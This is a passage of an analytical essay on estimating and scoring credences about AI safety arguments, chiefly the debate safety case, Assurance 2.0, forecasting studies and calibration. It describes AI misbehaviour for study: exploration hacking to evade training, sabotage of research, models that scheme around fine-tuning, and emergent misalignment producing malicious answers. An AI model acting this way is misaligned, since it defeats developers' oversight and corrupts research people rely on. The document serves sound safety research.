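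A protocol can expose this dependence. Before any discussion, the facilitator can ask each expert to write down the arguments behind their number, and then report how many distinct arguments the panel has. A funder should give much less weight to a panel of twenty people with two distinct arguments than to a panel of six people with six. The facilitator can also invite someone who has tried to break the method in a new way. But only new proofs, experiments or objections can add independent evidence, and another Delphi round doesn't by itself supply any.

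Panel selection is the easiest problem to fix. People who think AI risk is overblown rarely spend years studying it, and are less likely to volunteer for a long survey about it. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form and asked experts to rate only the risks in their own areas. They acknowledge that both choices may have produced a more worried panel. A panel on debate could be biased in either direction, because people join the field thinking alignment is hard but work on debate thinking it might succeed.

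Organisers can recruit complexity theorists, psychologists who study judgement, and forecasters with good records, and report each group's answers separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. Outsiders would need a briefing on debate. If proponents of debate write the whole briefing, the outsiders will start from the same arguments as everyone else, so a critic of debate should write half of it.

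## Building a credence from the premises of an argument

A panel can agree on a 70% credence in a conclusion without anyone knowing which part of the argument the doubt comes from. To find out, an analyst can write the argument out as premises, ask for a credence in each, and calculate what those credences imply for the conclusion. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues suits this approach because it states what has to be true for the system to be safe. They wrote its claims as true or false, but thought a real safety case should preferably use probabilities.

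### The premises of the debate safety case

The case concerns an AI agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The argument that it won't sabotage the research needs five assumptions:

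- *Exploration guarantees.* Training can only reinforce strategies that a debater tries. A model might deliberately avoid some high-scoring ones so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. A guarantee would be evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. Developers could then infer, when its scores level off, that it has learned to play well.
- *No obfuscated arguments.* Good play leads to honesty only if dishonesty loses. The case therefore needs rules, such as those of prover-estimator debate, that stop obfuscated arguments from winning.
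- *Good human input.* Human judgements, simulated by a model, settle the small questions at the end of each debate. Random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a bias that most judges share.
- *Continued online training.* The agent's answers and actions go on being debated after deployment, and the results keep updating the model. This should stop its error rate from rising as its work changes.
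- *Low-stakes use.* Some errors will remain, so a few of them must not be enough to cause a disaster. The developer has to show that effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run.

The case makes four main claims. Exploration guarantees support the first, that the agent has become good at the game. The second, that good players are mostly honest, requires both good human input and no obfuscated arguments. Online training supports the third, that honesty lasts, and low-stakes use supports the fourth, that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

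Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain exploration guarantees, and they expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### From four credences to one

Suppose a researcher gives each of the four main claims a credence of 0.8. If the claims are independent, her credence that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.

They probably aren't independent. A technique that shows the agent isn't holding back during training might also show that it won't start behaving differently once deployed. If the researcher learned that the first claim was true, she should then become more confident of the third. The general rule allows for this:

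P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Here P(B | A) means her credence in B assuming that A is true. If the four numbers on the right are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the result is 0.62.

If she has no idea how the claims are related, she can say only that the probability that all four are true lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Imagine 100 equally likely scenarios, with each claim false in 20 of them. If all four are false in the same 20, then all four are true in the other 80. But if each is false in a different 20, at least one is false in 80 scenarios, and all four are true in only 20. In general, the highest possible value is her credence in the least likely claim. The lowest is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false, or zero if that sum is more than 1.

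### A failed safety case doesn't show that debate breaks

The agent is safe enough for this use if all four claims are true, and it may still be safe if one of them is false. The researcher's credence that the agent is safe therefore can't be lower than 0.41. To get her actual credence, she also has to consider the other 59% of cases, where at least one claim is false. If she thinks the agent would be safe in half of those, her total is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.70.

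Half may be too high, but zero would be too low. A developer may fail to obtain an exploration guarantee for a model that was never holding anything back. If stability fails, prover-estimator debate becomes less useful but no less safe. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes where a mistake would be severe, so the remaining errors might be mostly harmless.

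A developer should have to show that a system is safe before deploying it, so the weakness of the case in 2025 is a good reason for a developer not to rely on that case, but a much weaker reason to believe that debate fails.

A lower bound on the probability that debate breaks needs a separate argument. One could argue that most important research questions are unstable, that developers will train on them anyway under rules without a guarantee, and that the debaters will then learn to win with obfuscated arguments. If the first premise has probability 0.6, and each later one has probability 0.6 given the earlier ones, the lower bound is about 0.22. Together with the 0.41 for safety, that leaves 0.37 that neither argument covers. Two people who accept all these numbers could still disagree about how to divide the 0.37, and it would help them to know that this is their only disagreement.

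### An attempt on a real safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a published safety case template. The template is an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks, mainly because the system isn't capable enough.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, in which every step from the evidence to the main claim has to be logically valid. This usually means stating side-claims, for example that a test resembled real conditions. The developer and outside critics then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument, and either refute them or change the system or the argument. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough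 to accept. Assessors assign probabilities only once the logic is sound. They also consider how much the evidence raised the credence in a claim, since a test that moves it from 90% to 91% has contributed little.

Barrett and colleagues worked with a fragment about new types of attack. It claims that the company would detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. They invented these numbers for illustration:

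| Step | Credence in the step, given the evidence | Credence in its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day. | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The company revises the safety case within 5 days. | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The company takes the system offline within 1 day. | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh component, at 0.8, is that the three steps follow one another without delay.

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine these numbers. The *product* method multiplies all seven, which gives 0.17. The *sum of doubts* method subtracts each number from 1 to get a doubt, then subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which the analyst rounds up to 0. Only the product method assumes that the components are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both do. The sum of doubts is the same lower limit that gave 0.2 for the debate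 case, and it holds however the components are related.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the fragment. If all seven components get the same probability, each needs about 99.3% under either method. The two methods agree here because small doubts rarely overlap enough to matter. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% for each. Even then, 95% for the whole case would be far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe. It's hard to imagine an expert who could tell 99.3% from 98% when judging whether executives would really shut down a profitable product.

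The numbers were more useful for comparing doubts. One defeater was that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Refuting it might raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.85, which would lift the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Another defeater was that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol. Refuting it might raise a 0.8 to 0.9, which would lift the total only to 0.20. A safety team with time to investigate only one defeater can see which refutation would help more, even if nobody believes the totals.

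#### The language-model panel

Someone still has to supply the numbers for each component. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel of 50 experts simulated by GPT-4o-mini, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points.

The panel of simulated experts was tested on 100 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and, on these questions, better calibrated. That is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated just by staying close to the overall share of questions that resolve yes. The final average also gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed less between rounds, which could reward an expert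 for ignoring a good argument.

The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being sustained, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The answers varied by only 4 to 7 points over ten runs, which Barrett and colleagues saw as an advantage. This consistency lets outsiders reproduce the numbers, but a model can make the same mistake in every run. Some of the defeaters, at least as the paper lists them, also fail the clarity test. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is hard to deny on any reading, so a high probability for it means little.

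#### What they concluded about the numbers

Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the overall figure has little meaning as an absolute probability, and recommend using such figures to compare versions of an argument. Safety practitioners seem at least as sceptical. In an interview study the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues still think developers should go through the process, with outside critics, because it improves the safety case. They suggest that the most realistic goal may be a detailed understanding of the risks that is shared by, for instance, developers and regulators.

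They also pass on a suggestion from Bloomfield and Rushby to put the probability inside the claim. A developer could argue that the chance of losses above some amount is at most some percentage, instead of asking how confident we are that the system is safe. The debate safety case already does part of this by allowing the agent a stated rate of errors.

### The multiple-stage objection

Both of Barrett and colleagues' methods penalise thoroughness, because each extra uncertain component lowers the total. If the debate researcher used the five assumptions instead of the four claims and gave each assumption 0.8, the product would fall from 0.41 to 0.33, although she had learned nothing new about debate. To keep her credence of 0.8 in the claim that good players are honest, she would need to give about 0.89 to each of the two assumptions behind it, if they are independent.

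Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog of it in response to his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. The blogger split the book's argument into five stages and gave them probabilities whose product is 2.6%: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems can then defeat humanity.

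According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

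Bentham's Bulldog knew about the objection and had a reasonable reply. He said he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages each time. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget how many things must hold for it to be true. Refusing to split up an argument would make that mistake harder to spot.

Harms answered that you can say you have assumed the earlier stages and still not adjust enough. If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligent systems, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, and better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose that this raises his estimate of the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 60%, and of the chance that nobody shuts the systems down from 40% to 60%. The product then triples to 7.8%.

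Splitting an argument into stages can also push a probability up. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds safe for any one year. That person ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. The distortion lowers the probability of whichever conclusion requires every stage to go a certain way. For debate, that conclusion is "the system is safe", so a long safety case will tend to make debate look worse than it is.

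The best protection is to do the calculation more than once. The researcher can group the premises differently, write out the case for the opposite conclusion, and give a direct credence in the conclusion before she sees the product. If her direct answer is 0.7 and the product is 0.33, she has to find out why. She may have thought of ways for debate to work that the safety case leaves out, or she may have overlooked how many things have to go right.

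### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a correction for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

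The correction matters far more for deployment than for funding. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of catastrophic sabotage at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times as high. Now suppose a funder has an argument that puts the chance that debate breaks at 30%. With the same 5% chance of a flaw, and a 60% chance that debate breaks if the argument is flawed, her credence rises only to 31.5%.

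The researcher should not count the same doubt twice. Her 0.8 for each claim already covers the possibility that the claim is false. "Not A" should cover only what the calculation leaves out, such as a missing premise, an invalid step or an arithmetic mistake.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a flaw in its model. The designers understood the theory but left out one reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In the debate case, a flaw of theory might be that people couldn't reach the truth about AI research even by checking every possible argument. A flaw in the model might be that real judges' errors don't behave as assumed in the proof, and a flaw in the calculation would be an ordinary mistake in the proof.

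Their main example is the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Physicists had calculated that its chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

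A second argument can reduce this kind of doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with tests that tempt the model to misbehave, or with evidence from its internal workings. They think several imperfect arguments might together make a decent safety case. But the benefit is much smaller if the same team makes the same assumption in each.

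### How often published arguments turn out wrong

To use the formula, the researcher needs a rough estimate of how often arguments like hers are flawed. Ord and colleagues started from retractions, citing a model of biomedical journals which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower limit, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

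Closer checks find many more mistakes, though most are small. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals into Lean. An AI audit found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, which made the theorem false as stated. Nearly all of these errors were trivial. One theorem, for example, failed only for polynomials with no variables.

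The audit also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own translations, which mathematicians had already reviewed by hand. A computer-checked debate theorem could have the same problem. The computer verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does.

*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a similar project in economics and computation, a field closer to the theory of debate. When the paper was written, the project had found no fatal mistakes, but it had found unstated assumptions and true theorems whose published proofs were wrong and had to be replaced.

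Surveys by language models give higher figures. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of AI papers, depending on where they were published. Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025) reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6% across fields of mathematics. It doesn't report a systematic check by human mathematicians, and it gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others. These figures are weak evidence about how many papers are wrong, because a language model's flags aren't confirmed errors.

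Cryptography may be the best comparison for debate, because its theorems also concern opponents who look for any weakness. SPHINCS+ is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In 2020, researchers reported that its original "tight" security proofs, which were meant to give the strongest guarantees, were flawed. *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*, by Meijers, Barbosa and colleagues, later gave a new, computer-checked proof. As with the first version of prover-estimator debate, the original proofs were wrong but repairable.

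These cases suggest how to arrive at a number like the imaginary researcher's 2% for the claim that no rules make honesty win, even on stable problems. She might give a 10% chance that the published proof has a serious flaw, and a 20% chance that, if it does, nobody could repair it or find other rules that work, which multiply to 2%. There are far too few debate theorems to get either figure by counting, but both are easier to argue about than the 2% alone.

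A correct proof can also be about a different system from the one people use. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives the example of Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a secret key. Each device sends the other a point with two coordinates, and the owner then confirms that both screens show the same six-digit code. In 2009 the cryptographer Lindell published a rigorous proof that this was secure. In his version the code depended on both coordinates, but real devices computed it from only the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could change the second coordinates without altering the code. When the attacker did this, both devices ended up with a key of zero a quarter of the time, and the attacker knew that key.

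Debate could easily have the same problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words before debate training worked, and a theorem about debaters without such a limit might not apply to debaters with one. A developer who cites a theorem in a safety case would have to show that the training game follows the theorem's rules, including details that look unimportant.

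## Scoring credences against settled questions

Writing out an argument makes a credence easier to inspect, but it doesn't show whether the person who stated the credence is good at stating them. To find that out, we need settled questions, whose answers are now known, and a rule for scoring the person's credences on them.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the researcher gave 70% to a claim, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it turned out true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it turned out false. Lower scores are better, and her overall score is the average over all her settled claims. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

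The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to the answer that turned out to be correct, so lower is better. A 70% credence in a claim scores 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false. A 50% credence always scores 0.69.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at extreme credences. Giving a false claim 99.9% instead of 99% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. Giving a false claim 100% makes the logarithmic penalty infinite, and no later success can make up for that. For credences between 20% and 80%, the choice of rule matters little. A developer who says she is 99.9% sure that a system is safe should probably be judged by the logarithmic score.

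Logarithmic scores also add up the way evidence does. Suppose one person gave 95% to some precise version of "debate breaks" and another gave 70%. An onlooker who trusted them equally beforehand should favour the first by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, if the claim turns out true, and the second by 6 to 1 if it turns out false. Over many independent claims, these ratios multiply, and the logarithm of their product is the difference between the two people's total scores.

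Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the researcher expects her best score when she states her true credence. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose her true credence is q and she states p. She expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. So overstating or understating her credence by any amount makes her expected score worse.

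Without the squaring, the penalty would reward exaggeration. If it were the plain distance from the truth, a forecaster whose true credence was 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only among people who care about their expected score. In a tournament with a single prize for the best score, an entrant may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating.

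### Ten claims, taken apart

As an invented example, suppose the researcher gives credences to ten claims about oversight experiments whose results are due within a year, and five of the claims turn out to be true.

| Credence | Claims | True | Share true | Squared gap between credence and share true | Squared gap between share true and the overall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
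| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| All ten (average per claim) | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.019 | 0.075 |

Her Brier score is 0.194. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

- *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between her credences and the share of claims that came true at each level, here 0.019.
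- *Discrimination* measures how far she separated true claims from false ones. It is 0.075 here, and she earned most of it with the two claims at 90%.
- *Base-rate uncertainty* is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the claims.

The sum is 0.019 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.194. Someone who gave all ten claims 50% would have had no calibration error but a worse score, 0.25, because a funder could not have used her credences to choose which claims to bet on.

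Scores on different sets of claims shouldn't be compared because of the third part. If 95% of the claims in a set are true, someone who assigns 95% to every claim scores about 0.05, which looks far better than 0.194 but takes no skill.

The table doesn't show that the researcher is overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated, even though only two of the four claims in the 70% row came true. Someone whose 70% credences were exactly right would see two or fewer of four claims come true about 35% of the time. On these ten claims, perfectly accurate credences would produce an average calibration error of 0.046 through luck alone, more than twice hers.

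### How many settled claims a verdict needs

A funder wants to know whether the claims to which a researcher assigns 80% credence turn out to be true 80% of the time or only 65%. At 65%, she is wrong nearly twice as often as her credences imply.

With ten settled claims, the funder expects an average of 8 to be true if the researcher is well calibrated and 6.5 if she is overconfident, a difference that chance could easily produce. If he calls her overconfident whenever six or fewer are true, he will catch an overconfident researcher only 49% of the time and wrongly accuse a well-calibrated one 12% of the time.

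With fifty claims he expects 40 or 32.5. Drawing the line at 35 catches the overconfident researcher 81% of the time and wrongly accuses the other 6% of the time. Experimenters commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The usual formula for that standard also gives about fifty:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

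Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Distinguishing a hit rate of 80% from one of 75% by the same standard would take about 420 claims.

The funder can update his odds as claims are settled, without waiting for a yes-or-no verdict. If he starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and exactly 80% of the claims come true, his odds that she is well calibrated rise to 1.7 to 1 after ten claims and 15 to 1 after fifty. He can also count claims she gave 20%, since that is the same as an 80% credence that they are false.

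Few researchers will see fifty theoretical claims settled. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and theorists have since settled about five claims about its rules, on a generous count. These include that honesty can win on stable problems and that the first proof of this was faulty. At that rate, settling fifty would take eighty years. A researcher would also need to have recorded a credence of 80% or 20% in each claim before it was settled.

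Claims about the same method also tend to be true or false together. If the outcomes of any two had a correlation of just 0.1, fifty claims would give the funder about as much information as eight or nine independent ones.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasters have the best-known calibration record. Murphy and Robert Winkler checked several years of rain forecasts from Chicago in the 1970s and found that, across nearly the whole scale, the stated probabilities matched how often it rained. A forecaster who says 80% today knows by tomorrow whether it rained, and can collect fifty such forecasts within a few years.

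Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that about 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of the events they called certain didn't. They did little better inside their own specialism than outside it. Many of those who were wrong said they had been nearly right, or right except about the timing.

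Weather forecasters get better feedback than Tetlock's experts, and they also start from good physical models. A theorist who predicts that debate will fail is worse off than Tetlock's experts in both respects. She has no reliable model of very advanced systems, and she can dismiss an unwelcome experiment on today's AI as irrelevant to them.

### A result that researchers did not expect

The closest thing alignment has to a famous test of foresight is the result reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, February 2025). The team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose the architects of the Holocaust. It gave badly misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions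 the team had selected, and 6% of the time on a set the team had fixed in advance.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know about the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, the paper's last author, describing the survey. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. In *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, Evans told Filan that "people really did not predict this kind of thing".

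Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea, because people who know the answer are poor judges of what they would have said. Without a record made beforehand, nobody could tell who had really predicted the finding. After publication, several commenters called it obvious. Another said that he had predicted it and was still surprised, but his prediction was only that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which fits almost any outcome. In the *Peer Review File* for the version in *Nature*, one referee called the generalisation "very surprising". Another accepted at first that the observation was original, but later wrote that it wasn't surprising, given earlier work on how models refuse requests. The authors replied that refusing harmful requests is different from behaving maliciously towards ordinary users.

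The survey is still weak evidence about calibration. Respondents rated their surprise instead of stating probabilities, so their answers can't be put into a scoring rule. The findings all came from closely related experiments, so they are closer to one settled question than to many. Teams also have most reason to run such a survey when their own result has startled them, and some results will startle even well-calibrated people, because some of the many things they give low credences to will happen.

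A fairer test would ask people about a team's experiments, including the dull ones, before anyone knew the results. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) comes closer to this. Three or four researchers and ten AI models made predictions before each of six safety experiments, and both the people and the models were often wrong.

### Forecasting which training data will do harm

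In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular fault, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. They then fine-tuned the models and measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions.

One of their measures captures only discrimination. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 50%. Leading AI models that only read the question and a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. The best system scored 80%, with a Brier score of 0.134. It used an AI model to rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier outcomes, then combined those ratings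 with the fault's base rate and how often the target model already showed it.

Chen and colleagues also gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol without the formula. It distinguished more dangerous datasets from less dangerous ones almost as well, at 78.5%, but its probabilities were less accurate than the base rate. About 22% of the test cases showed the fault, and predicting 22% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.206.

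The same could easily be true of people. A researcher may be good at ranking alignment methods from most to least promising but give percentages that are all much too high. A funder with one grant to give needs only the ranking, but a developer deciding whether a risk is acceptable also needs accurate percentages.

### Picking the better of two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. For each of 45 pairs, the five experts on that topic each spent about nine minutes before choosing the idea they thought had done better.

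The majority choice was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%. If five people toss coins for nine pairs, the luckiest of them will get about 69% right on average, so the experts' best scores are no evidence that any of them could do the task.

The panel's score of 22 out of 45 doesn't prove that experts do no better than chance. The pairs came from a difficult part of the test set, and a panel with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly about one time in twelve. The experts also gave no probabilities, so the study can't show whether they knew they were guessing.

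Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. This system got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and the other leading models of the day did little better. The fine-tuned system also got 63.6% on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized results.

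By October 2026 the best models no longer needed special training to predict results better than chance, at least on small experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight standard tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five models then saw each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Of the 269 changes the team could analyse, Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82%, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation (an R² of 0.49). The worst model, Kimi K3, got 69% of the directions right, with an R² of 0.13. No people took the test, so we can't tell how they would compare.

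To check a forecaster's calibration, we have to group experiments by what the forecaster predicted. Bansal and colleagues instead group them by what happened, and conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But any uncertain forecaster seems to underestimate large changes when experiments are grouped this way, because the largest results are partly surprises. Dividing the study's R² of 0.49 by its fitted slope of 0.61 implies that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so if anything the model slightly overestimated changes.

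People make the same mistake about experts. If someone collects ten shocking results and finds that an expert had thought each of them unlikely, he has learned nothing about her calibration, because he picked only things that happened. He would need to collect everything she thought unlikely and count how many of those things happened.

### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

A low score is less of a problem when the forecaster knows what caused it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20% right, and the 15 AI models got between 14% and 26%.

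The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, though they did better on outcomes that the experts rated as more feasible to predict.

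The experts' top group can hold no more than about a fifth of the questions, because overall accuracy was 20% and accuracy in every other group was at least 5%. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so later models may assess their own limits more accurately.

Anyone collecting credences about alignment could easily also ask how far each claim can be judged without running the experiment or finding the proof. If an expert gives a claim 70% but rates it as barely predictable, that is a reason for a funder to pay for the experiment. It is unknown whether such ratings would work as well for claims about debate, because the experts in SciPredict could draw on well-established sciences and recognise when an outcome followed from known principles.

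### From experiments to theory

A funder would like to treat a good record of predicting experiments as a reason to trust someone's credence in a theoretical claim. One argument for this is that many such claims are partly experimental, such as whether training finds the honest strategy and whether judges can keep up with the systems they judge. Someone who predicts today's debate experiments well has at least some relevant skill, though it may become less relevant as systems grow less like those she has seen.

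Some forecasting skill also seems general. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that spending about an hour reading a booklet on probability improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year of questions on world affairs. Habits like starting from a base rate and avoiding needlessly extreme credences should help with any kind of claim.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked AI models to forecast the effects of changes in 336 small machine-learning experiments, sometimes after reading an AI-written explanation of why the change should work. The explanations did not produce a confirmed gain in accuracy. In one set of experiments, on the toxicity of molecules, they brought repeated forecasts of the same result 64.5% closer together, but the average error barely changed. When the researchers instead supplied a mechanism they knew to be true, the error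 fell by 2.6 percentage points. Members of a field who have all read the same persuasive argument could easily come to agree more closely without forecasting any better.

The evidence against carry-over seems stronger so far. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers who had been theorising about misalignment for years, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted it. Predictive skill also varies widely within machine learning. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another. If skill transfers this badly between two kinds of classification problem, it is optimistic to expect it to transfer from classification problems to theorems.

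The forecasting systems of Wen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues did well because they had learned from thousands of settled cases of the same kind, and no such collection exists for theoretical claims about alignment. Fast feedback matters for research skill too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing a series of experiments to solve a problem. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts using less than half the computing time. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would judge an argument that no experiment will test for years.

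Experiments also usually report averages, so a good sense of what tends to work helps a lot in predicting their results. In a theorem about debate, honesty must win against *every* opponent, so a single strategy that lets a liar win refutes the theorem. Someone with excellent instincts about averages could still miss that strategy. Impressive mathematics can also mislead people. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and the experts often chose that idea anyway. Because the pairs were chosen to be misleading, this doesn't show how common the error is, but theoretical claims about debate invite it.

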